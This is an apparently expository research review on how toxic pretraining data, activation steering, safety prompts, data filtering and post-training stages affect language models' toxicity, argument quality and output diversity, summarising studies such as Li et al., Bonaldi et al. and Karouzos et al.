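If toxicity and sarcasm have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from sarcasm, compared with only 2 units if the overlap is 0.2. Li and colleagues suspected that rarely seen concepts overlap more with others. If so, a model trained on filtered text, where toxicity is rare, would lose more of its other abilities when its toxicity was suppressed.

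They tested the idea on tiny networks trained on sequences of four symbols. Three rules each arranged the symbols in a different repeating order, and each rule produced four sequences, one for each starting symbol. The networks therefore had 12 sequences to represent in activations with only four dimensions. With that many directions in so little space, the highest entanglement cannot be below

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

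The researchers made one of three rules rarer than the others, varied its share of the training data, and trained ten networks on each mixture. They estimated that entanglement in a space this small is naturally around 0.8. As the rare rule's share grew, its sequences became less entangled, approaching the average for the others.

The toy sequences were unrelated to each other, but toxicity and sarcasm often occur in the same sentence. Training on more 4chan posts might help a model separate the two, or it might strengthen the association between them.

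### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a much smaller predecessor of Olmo 3 with about a billion weights. The training data for every version included the same amount of C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues had filtered. Li and colleagues added enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, for a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained each version twice.

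Adding 4chan text hardly reduced the models' ability. The amount of clean text was constant, so any drop could not have come from having less of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so they added political argument and forum slang as well as abuse. A useful control would add the same amount of civil political discussion from another forum. Without this control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of informal argument.

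To test how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers used Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements, many of them hostile to one of 13 demographic groups. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. Each probe predicted whether people had labelled a statement as toxic. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but produced more heads whose probes were highly accurate, and these heads are the most useful for suppressing toxicity.

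The probes show that toxicity became easier to detect inside the model, but not that it became less entangled with other concepts. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy networks. The words closest to the toxicity direction included "Gay" in the model trained on C4 alone, and "Jew" and "Jews" in the one also trained on 4chan. Pushing a model away from such a direction could make it mention these groups less often, the same side effect that Welbl and colleagues feared from strong filters.

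### Steering the model as it writes

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. In its simplest form,

$$h' = h+\lambda v$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the toxicity direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the push. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from toxicity. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. They also tried a prompt that asked for respectful, unbiased text.

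Perspective scored the models' continuations of 3,000 Toxigen prompts and 3,000 of Gehman and colleagues' web prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used loss on ordinary web pages as a stand-in for general ability; lower loss is better.

| Intervention | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Web prompts, clean data | Web prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
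| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, with a Toxigen score of 49.50 compared with 41.40. Weak steering reduced its score to 16.25, but reduced the clean model's score only to 36.30. The two models had similar losses after weak steering, at 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss to 2.88 and still did not bring its score down to 16.25.

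The advantage was smaller on the web prompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model matched medium steering of the clean model on toxicity, with a loss of 2.65 compared with the clean model's 2.72. At lower levels of toxicity, the two models were nearly even. The 4chan model had a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.33 at 2.88. The Toxigen results may overstate the method's benefit, because Li and colleagues trained the probes on Toxigen statements and chose the 10% mixture after seeing that it had the lowest Toxigen score with steering. With more than 10% 4chan text, toxicity with steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

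Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose by 0.61, which means that the typical probability of each token fell by 46%, compared with 3% under weak steering. The clean model's loss rose by only 0.28 under strong steering. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, an equal push should have damaged that model less. But the same setting may push the two models by different distances, so the results neither confirm nor refute the entanglement idea. They do show that a weak push removed far more toxicity from the 4chan model than from the clean one.

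The prompt also worked better on the 4chan model, where it reduced toxicity on the web prompts from 46.08 to 24.84. It had almost no effect on the clean model. The benefit of toxic pretraining data therefore does not depend on steering.

The effect of keeping toxic text in pretraining depends on the kind of post-training. After ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions, the Toxigen score was 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the one with 10% 4chan text. After preference training with DPO, the scores were 38.86 and 27.45. The gap was wider on the web prompts, where the models scored 29.67 and 13.02. Their losses after DPO were similar, at 2.71 and 2.73. One possible reason is that fine-tuning trains a model only on good answers, while DPO also makes worse answers less likely, which may be easier if the model can detect what is wrong with them.

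### Whether steering preserves variety

As with data filters, a small change in loss is weak evidence that steering has preserved variety. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) measured variety directly, but it steered models towards faults in order to train systems to detect them. The study steered two versions of OLMo 2 towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source, at ten strengths. It measured variety across a set of responses by how much a compression program could shrink the set, since repetitive text shrinks more. Variety fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault. The variety of vocabulary within single responses fell less, and hardly changed for toxicity, so a reader who saw one steered response at a time could miss the repetition across responses.

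Steering away from toxicity may have different effects from steering towards it, and toxicity was the hardest of the four faults to steer towards. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports results for steering away from toxicity. Its own method left distinct-2 and distinct-3 nearly unchanged on Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A standard method, which steers along the average difference between activations on toxic and non-toxic text, reduced variety on Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Steering therefore does not have to make a model more repetitive, at least in its wording.

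If variety usually falls as steering gets stronger, a model that needs only weak steering should keep more variety. This is the best argument that toxic pretraining data could help preserve rhetorical diversity. A direct test would count the argument moves in political posts from models with similar levels of toxicity, such as Li and colleagues' weakly steered 4chan model and strongly steered clean one. The test should also cover the DPO models, because DPO made GPT-2 more repetitive as it became less toxic.

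### The case against simple filtering

The first argument for keeping toxic text was that it helps models with other tasks. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights on differently selected data. Removing documents with high Perspective toxicity scores made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The strictest filter kept 61% of the documents and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents instead raised performance by 1.7% and produced the models best at recognising toxicity.

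Longpre and colleagues also found that toxic text was most concentrated in books and web pages. One of their web collections had the widest vocabulary of any source. A toxicity filter may therefore remove more text from varied sources than from uniform ones, although varied training data does not guarantee varied output.

Some of the loss in performance could come from having less data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with small models trained on a small collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The amount of data does not explain all of Longpre and colleagues' results, however, since removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved question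 answering.

### Labelling harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful text but mark it as harmful. Li and colleagues compared their approach with two older methods that attach a toxicity score or a plain-language label to each training text, then prompt the trained model for non-toxic text. These methods scored 22.02 and 18.99 for toxicity on Toxigen, but 28.32 and 30.09 on the web prompts, only slightly below the clean model's 31.15. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both sets of prompts and had a lower loss.

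More recent work combines labels with rewriting and explanation. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights and then trained them further on maths problems, to see whether their safety would survive. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
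| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe. Adding a warning marker at random points in harmful text, then avoiding continuations that made the marker likely, reduced compliance to about 8%. With the marker introduced only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%.

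*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when these measures began. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, before the rewritten text and refusals were introduced. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe. When sampling used the warning marker to choose continuations, introducing the marker from the start worked best, and it also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart inside the model.

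*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used longer annotations. The researchers left harmful documents in place and inserted first-person comments that judged the content against a written set of values. They did the same for an equal amount of harmless text. Models with 3 billion weights trained this way followed the values and resisted harmful requests better than models trained on filtered or unmodified data. In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. Most of the improvement in following the values disappeared, which suggests that learning to predict the harmful text also helped.

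Compliance with harmful requests is different from toxicity. A model could refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still insult people in a political argument. These methods could also affect variety in ways that compliance tests would miss. Minder and colleagues had a single model write all their comments, more than 50 million, in the voice of one consistent character. That consistency may be desirable in an assistant's values, but it could make the assistant's arguments sound alike. Maini and colleagues used 12 prompts for their rewriting, with formats from podcasts to classroom lectures, which should reduce this uniformity somewhat.

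### When filtering works

Filtering has worked better for dangerous knowledge than for toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked much of that knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens intended to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from few documents. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. Mockery and anger are also tendencies, so filtering might leave more of them intact than its critics fear.

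*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a related explanation. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question partly because the question contains unfamiliar words. Most words in a toxic comment also appear in harmless text, so a model trained on few abusive uses of them has fewer cues that the comment is toxic.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) agree that deletion is weak but want to stop models from learning toxicity at all. They estimated which training examples contributed most to toxic output. Deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, and deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model's predictions much worse. They then kept the text but penalised the model for predicting the most harmful 2% of tokens. This made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times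 less toxic than methods such as DPO. Their models had no clear internal direction for toxicity, which Li and colleagues had hoped to strengthen.

The choice between these approaches depends partly on who controls the finished model. Anyone who runs a steered model on their own computer can switch the steering off, which in Li and colleagues' experiment would raise the Toxigen score from 16.25 to 49.50. They could also reverse it to produce toxic text, as Deshpande and colleagues did. A company that serves the model from its own computers can keep the steering in place, so it has more freedom to train on 4chan than a developer who publishes the weights.

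## Replies to hate speech with and without a safety prompt

A safety prompt, like steering, leaves a model's weights unchanged, so researchers can test its effect by running the same model with and without the prompt. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) did this for counterspeech, meaning replies to hate speech. They suspected that a general instruction to be harmless would make these replies vaguer, even though counterspeech is supposed to be civil anyway. The safety prompt weakened the arguments but hardly changed how repetitive they were.

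### The messages, the model and the raters

The hateful messages came from Stormfront, a white supremacist web forum. Bonaldi and colleagues started with the 350 longest posts in an existing dataset and kept the 200 that drew a conclusion from at least one premise, or stated reason. They added 27 partly rewritten posts, for a total of 227. A language model extracted the premises and conclusions, which were then corrected by two people, who also marked the hateful parts and the weakest part, meaning the easiest to argue against. The same two people checked a short statement of the stereotype behind each message, such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites".

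The researchers chose Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small open model, because they knew of no safety training in it. To check, they gave it 113 harmful requests without a safety prompt, and it answered 64 unsafely. The next version answered only 20 unsafely, which suggested that its developers had added some safety training. The safety prompt, which came from Mistral, told the model to help with care, respect and truth, to avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and to "promote fairness and positivity".

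The model wrote 1,626 replies, half with this safety prompt and half without it. In both cases it used four strategies: responding to the whole message, or only to its hateful part, its weakest part or its implied stereotype.

Seventeen graduate-level volunteers each spent an hour rating replies. They produced 285 sets of ratings for 235 different replies, because two people rated 50 of them. They used four scales from 1 to 5:

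| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | No relevant reason | Several reasons, all sound |
| Informativeness | No facts beyond those in the message | Several new facts, all correct |
| Relevance | A different topic or target | The right topic and target, with a detail from the message |
| Suitableness | Hateful, or attacks the author | Polite, and defends the group under attack |

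### Weaker arguments, similar repetition

| Measure | With safety prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency, rated by people | 3.043 | 3.377 |
| Argument quality, scored automatically | 3.864 | 4.004 |
| Safety, scored automatically | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Repetition rate | 6.923 | 6.806 |

Replies scored a third of a point higher on cogency without the safety prompt than with it (p = 0.017).

The safety prompt barely made the replies safer. The safety score is 1 minus the highest score that OpenAI's moderation service gave a reply for any type of harm, and the averages with and without the prompt differ by 0.004. Volunteers also rated the two sets of replies as nearly equally suitable. The model could be abusive, as its answers to the harmful requests showed, so asking for counterspeech was probably enough to keep its replies civil.

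The repetition rate measures how many of the word sequences in a set of texts occur more than once. It was less than 2% higher with the safety prompt, and the direction depended on the strategy:

| Target of the reply | Cogency with prompt | Cogency without | Repetition with prompt | Repetition without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 2.778 | 3.533 | 7.110 | 6.443 |
| Hateful part | 3.056 | 3.286 | 5.924 | 6.486 |
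| Weakest part | 3.033 | 3.221 | 5.829 | 6.118 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.274 | 3.483 | 8.462 | 8.176 |

For two of the four strategies, replies were more repetitive without the safety prompt, so the experiment gives almost no evidence that the prompt reduced variety in wording, though it gives fair evidence that the prompt weakened arguments. It also measured variety only across replies to different messages, not among replies to the same message.

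Most of the loss in cogency came from replies to the whole message, where the gap was 0.755 (p = 0.014). The gap was about 0.2 for each of the other strategies, which was not statistically significant on its own. The automatic argument score, which comes from a classifier trained on human ratings of counterarguments, shows a similar pattern across all the replies. Removing the safety prompt raised the score most when the model responded to the whole message, and slightly lowered it when the model responded to the hateful or weakest part.

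The safety prompt thus seems to have done the most harm when the model wasn't told what to argue against. With the safety prompt, telling the model to address the stereotype raised cogency from 2.778 to 3.274, closing about two-thirds of the gap. A developer who needs a safety prompt may be able to recover much of the lost cogency with a more specific instruction. But each average is based on only 31 to 42 ratings, so the pattern needs a larger test.

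### Stock phrases

Bonaldi and colleagues suspect that repetition and weak argument are connected, because the safety prompt led to more calls to action that sound kind but give no reasons. They counted phrases such as "let's embrace", "we should strive to" and "it is important to", and found 58.6% of them in the replies written with the safety prompt. The model also used these phrases without the prompt, but if the count covered all the replies, they were about 40% more common with it.

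One message claimed that no amount of aid could bring Black people into the civilised world. With the safety prompt, the model called the statement harmful, unethical and dehumanising, said it ignored social, economic and historical factors and led to discrimination, and urged everyone to work towards a fairer society. Without the prompt, it replied that science does not support the claim, because civilisation depends on culture and cooperation, not on physical abilities. Unlike this specific rebuttal, the reply with the safety prompt would suit almost any racist post. It was also four sentences long, although the instructions allowed only two.

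### Aiming at one part of the message

Replies to the implied stereotype had the highest average cogency, at 3.377 compared with 3.175 for replies to the whole message. They were also the most repetitive, at 8.458 compared with 6.985. Bonaldi and colleagues explain that each volunteer saw only a few replies, from a mixture of strategies, and so would not have noticed the repetition. The repetition may come from the format of the stereotypes. Each one names a group and makes an accusation, so two quite different posts about immigrants can become nearly the same instruction.

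Someone who receives a single reply might therefore find this strategy the most convincing, but a regular reader of the forum would keep seeing the same argument. The gain in cogency is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant and these replies ranked last on the automatic argument score.

Replies to the weakest part were the least repetitive, but they had the lowest average cogency and contained the fewest facts. Whether the model addressed a premise or a conclusion mattered more. Replies to premises averaged 2.532 for informativeness, significantly higher than the 1.711 for replies to conclusions. A premise is often a factual claim that evidence can rebut, while a conclusion about how to treat a group is more likely to prompt an appeal to fairness.

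### How far the result extends

The volunteers often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.2 to 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The main result is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because the researchers compared four scales, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. This problem is less serious because they had singled out cogency in their research question.

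The wording of the safety prompt may matter as much as its purpose. A model told to promote fairness and positivity will probably write uplifting sentences, as GPT-3.5 did when Churina and Jaidka told it to be positive and constructive. A prompt that only prohibited abuse might leave the arguments intact. Rerunning the experiment without the line about positivity would be an easy way to test this.

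The experiment used one small model from 2023, English messages and a single forum. It changed only the prompt, so it did not measure how safety training changes a model's weights. Bonaldi and colleagues suspect from a preliminary look at other models that preference training could limit counterspeech more deeply, but they did not test this.

The researchers conclude that current safeguards may be poorly designed even for tasks that need high standards of safety. They do not recommend removing safeguards, but conclude that developers should balance helpfulness and harmlessness better. They also want a person to check automatically generated counterspeech before anyone posts it.

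### Fine-tuning on other people's replies

Other researchers have fine-tuned models to write counterspeech and measured how varied the replies were. The variety depended heavily on who had written the training examples.

One widely used dataset contains replies that paid crowd workers wrote to hate speech on Reddit. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* that many of these replies followed templates, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable." Replies by ordinary Reddit users were less polite but more specific to the post they answered.

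Models trained on the two sources differed in the same way. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) reports a variety score equivalent to distinct-1 for Llama 2 models trained in several ways. The score was 0.03 after fine-tuning on the crowd workers' replies and 0.12 after fine-tuning on real Reddit replies that had led to relatively civil conversations. The crowd workers' own replies scored 0.09, so the model trained on them was much less varied than its training data.

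The same researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a classifier expected to lead to civil conversation. When they applied this to the model already trained on crowd workers' replies, its variety score fell to 0.00 after rounding, and it used only words that appeared in the human replies. It still scored 0.80 on an automatic measure of text quality, higher than the 0.74 for the human replies. Song and colleagues found that replies from this kind of reinforcement learning were the most polite of those they compared, but also generic and repetitive. These replies had a median specificity score of 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3 for replies from prompting alone.

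Preference training does not always have this effect. In *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 with DPO to prefer counterspeech over sentences that supported the hateful message. The novelty of its English replies rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.1%. But novelty usually measures how much a text differs from the training examples, so replies can be novel and still resemble one another. The researchers did not measure toxicity.

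Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, measured both the toxicity and the variety of a model's replies. They prompted Llama 2 to act as a Reddit moderator and reply respectfully to 128 toxic comments from political forums, then compared 36 combinations of training data and context. They scored toxicity with Perspective and calculated variety as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between replies.

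| Version of the model | Variety | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.562 | 0.050 |
| Trained on crowd workers' replies | 0.545 | 0.142 |
| Trained on curated counterspeech | 0.754 | 0.119 |
| The same, with earlier comments in the prompt | 0.808 | 0.086 |
| Trained on curated counterspeech and political Reddit | 0.794 | 0.176 |

Fine-tuning usually made replies both more varied and more toxic, but not in a fixed proportion. Training on crowd workers' replies nearly tripled toxicity without increasing variety. Training on curated counterspeech and showing the model the preceding comments produced more varied replies than adding political Reddit posts did, with half the toxicity.

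Fine-tuning shortened the average reply from about 73 tokens to 17, which exaggerates the gain in variety because short texts have fewer words in common. Still, the model without fine-tuning was clearly formulaic, since 90% of its replies contained at least one standard moderation phrase. Newer models may have a wider vocabulary. In *ParsCN* (2026), a dataset of Persian counterspeech, GPT-4o had a distinct-1 score of 0.410, compared with 0.384 for human writers, and replies from every source had low toxicity. However, replies can have a high distinct-1 score and still repeat the same platitude.

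Cima and colleagues asked about 4,800 crowd workers to rate replies from seven versions of the model. The workers found the four fine-tuned versions more human, but less relevant, adequate and persuasive than the formulaic original. They agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict, so only the averages are informative. The apparent conflict with Bonaldi and colleagues' experiment, where stock phrases were associated with weaker arguments, may arise because the two studies measured different qualities. Cogency depends on the number and soundness of the reasons, but adequacy here meant only that a reply was suitable as counterspeech, and a familiar moderator's tone could be enough for that.

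Much of the extra variety was also not very useful. When the model was trained on curated counterspeech and political Reddit posts, 80% of its replies contained no sign of moderation, such as a request to the commenter or an appeal to a norm. One reply to a vulgar joke about the political slogan "red tide" only suggested that the slogan was about the colour. A toxicity filter could remove the roughly 13% of replies that were toxic, but it would keep the many more that were harmless and did not answer the abuse.

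## Where variety is lost in post-training: Olmo 3

The counterspeech models became more or less varied depending on whose replies they learned from. An assistant goes through several stages of post-training, each with its own data, so a developer who wants to keep variety needs to know which stage removes it. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that preference training made a model's summaries more alike. But their comparison began with a fine-tuned model, so it didn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured each stage separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and found that fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on the range of words a model considers at each step and on the range of its finished outputs.

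*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), tracks the loss of variety throughout Olmo 3's post-training. No stage adds only safety data, and the researchers did not measure toxicity. Their results are therefore evidence about post-training in general. They can show at which stage the model's outputs become less varied, but not whether reducing toxicity is the cause.

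### Three routes from one base model

The researchers tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion weights. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three routes the developers had used to post-train it.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model is first fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through preference training on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

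The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its preference training used about 260,000 pairs.

The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a mixture of these.

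The 15 tasks included summarising, mathematics, programming, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and every model answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring their answers.

### The loss at each stage

The table shows the change in semantic diversity, measured as mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The open-ended rows are averages calculated from the individual results for four of the 15 tasks: general requests, everyday chatbot requests, stories and contested topics.

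| Route and tasks | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Think, open-ended | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Instruct, open-ended | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93 |
| RL-Zero, open-ended | – | – | −10 | 90 |

Across all tasks, the Think route lost most of its variety at fine-tuning, which left preference training little to remove. The Instruct route lost less at fine-tuning and much more at preference training. Since both routes apply the same methods in the same order, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition affects at which stage the loss occurs. It had little effect on how much variety remained, as the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both finished models.

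On open-ended tasks, which are the closest to political argument, fine-tuning removed nearly the same share of the variety in both routes: 60% in one and 56% in the other. The large difference in the overall averages comes from the other eleven tasks, where fine-tuning removed 63% and 31%. On news summaries, for example, it removed 70% and 20%. A developer who read only the averages might blame preference training for an Instruct model's repetitive essays, when most of the loss had already happened during fine-tuning.

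RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, perhaps because it changed the model so little. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge model rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time. But reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers. In the final stage of the Instruct route, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same maths problems.

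### Whether narrow data caused the loss

Karouzos and colleagues favour the explanation that two teachers write within a narrow range, and a model trained to imitate them learns that range. This fits the earlier result that GPT2-XL became repetitive after training on 640 statements that a single model had rewritten. The researchers advise developers who value variety to collect answers from several models with different training.

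However, Instruct fine-tuning began with the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Think fine-tuning had already cut average variety by 62%, to 38% of the base model's level. Instruct fine-tuning then raised it to 62% of that level, leaving the 38% loss.

This partly supports the case for broad data, which restored some variety to a model that had lost it. But it does not show how much variety a base model would keep if a developer fine-tuned it on the Instruct data from the start. Further training on almost any different material might also have disrupted the habits the model had learned from its two teachers. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery is partly an effect of retraining a collapsed model.

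The recovery with the broader data was also uneven. Embedding distance rose from 0.090 to 0.282 on one set of news summaries. On contested topics, where people would most want a range of views, it rose only from 0.100 to 0.141, far below the base model's 0.408. On everyday chatbot requests, it fell from 0.160 to 0.129.

The datasets also differed in more than breadth, since the Instruct data left out the written reasoning and added examples of using software tools. The three sources the paper names are all OpenAI models, so they may be less varied than three unrelated models would be. A cleaner test would fine-tune several copies of the base model on the same prompts, each with answers from a different number of unrelated teachers, such as one, two or ten.

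The researchers tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once, and report that variety did not recover on any task. This is nearly right for open-ended writing, where embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested topics and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories. But it doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled on both sets of news summaries.

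The extra variety may not have been worth having, since a judge model preferred the Reddit summaries to reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. Still, the answer format accounts for some of the uniformity in summaries, though very little in stories or discussions of values.

### Stories and contested topics

In stories, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can differ greatly. The next table compares stories with answers to PRISM, a collection of prompts the researchers used to test whether post-training imposes a single perspective on contested topics. Lexical diversity here is EAD, the length-corrected count of different word sequences.

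| Task and model | Lexical diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 1.16 |
| Stories, Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Stories, Instruct | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.02 |
| Contested topics, base | 0.24 | 0.41 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Contested topics, Think | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Contested topics, Instruct | 0.70 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

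In the Think model's stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checked only the wording would have concluded that post-training more than tripled the variety. Part of the lexical rise may have occurred just because post-training stopped the model from getting stuck repeating a phrase. EAD counts repetition within a text as well as between texts, so a base model with that problem will score low even if its 16 stories have nothing in common.

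GPT-4.1 mini rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons. This suggests that post-training helps a reader who wants one good story, though a reader who asks for 16 gets fewer distinct ideas.

On contested topics, both finished models lost about 78% of the base model's embedding distance. The researchers attribute the Think model's loss to its two teacher models, which they say could not represent the range of perspectives such questions need. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Instruct model lost just as much after learning from more sources. Memorisation also seems an unlikely cause, since the researchers found no measurable overlap between PRISM and the training data.

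On contested topics, the Think model's contradiction score stayed slightly above 1, where contradictions outweigh agreement, while the Instruct model's fell slightly below. The researchers read this as a sign that the Instruct model's stances had converged along with its phrasing, but they can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions come from different positions or from incoherence.

This evidence is weak because the score matches sentences by position and the answers to these prompts averaged 723 words across the models. On everyday chatbot requests, which the researchers also use as a test of competing values, the Instruct model stayed above 1.

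A model's answers can have a low embedding distance without taking one side, since 16 near-copies of a balanced answer would also score low. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish the spread of a model's outputs from the range of viewpoints they represent, and acknowledge that they measured only the spread.

### Lost errors and lost answers

Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from worthwhile alternatives, the researchers took six tasks with answers that a program can check and measured variety twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. If $D_a$ is the mean embedding distance among all the answers and $D_c$ the distance among the correct ones, the share of the loss that is not just the removal of errors is roughly

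$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

On the school maths problems, the Think model's $D_a$ fell by 0.121, from 0.172 to 0.051. Its $D_c$ fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the loss remained after wrong answers were excluded. The model made fewer mistakes, but it also explained correct solutions in fewer ways.

The share differed greatly between tasks. The researchers put it at 83% for requests with checkable format rules, between 57% and 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for one programming test, where most of the base model's variety was among failed answers. These percentages are rough. For another programming test, the paper gives 38%, but the scores in its table work out to about 65% for the finished Think model.

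Uniform answers are a particular problem when the usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of the 16 answers made the models less accurate than taking the first, because their answers tended to agree on the misconception.

Stories and political opinions have no such check. On contested topics, a judge model chose the finished models' answers over the base model's more than 90% of the time, so some of the variety lost there was probably rambling or irrelevant text. The 78% drop therefore doesn't measure the share of worthwhile arguments lost.

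### Whether other models lose as much

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Each version answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at a temperature of 1.0. A program then clustered answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 clusters on average, and the finished model's into 3.58. All ten of the finished model's answers fell into one cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

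This gap depends on answer length, which Liu capped at 40 tokens. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the finished model's answers formed 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. By this measure, answers as long as an ordinary political post might look almost as varied as the base model's.

Shared letter pairs reflect wording more than meaning, though. The finished model's answers formed a single cluster on 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions when compared by letter pairs, but on 79% when compared by embeddings. On 322 questions, the model varied its wording but kept the same meaning, much as Olmo 3 did.

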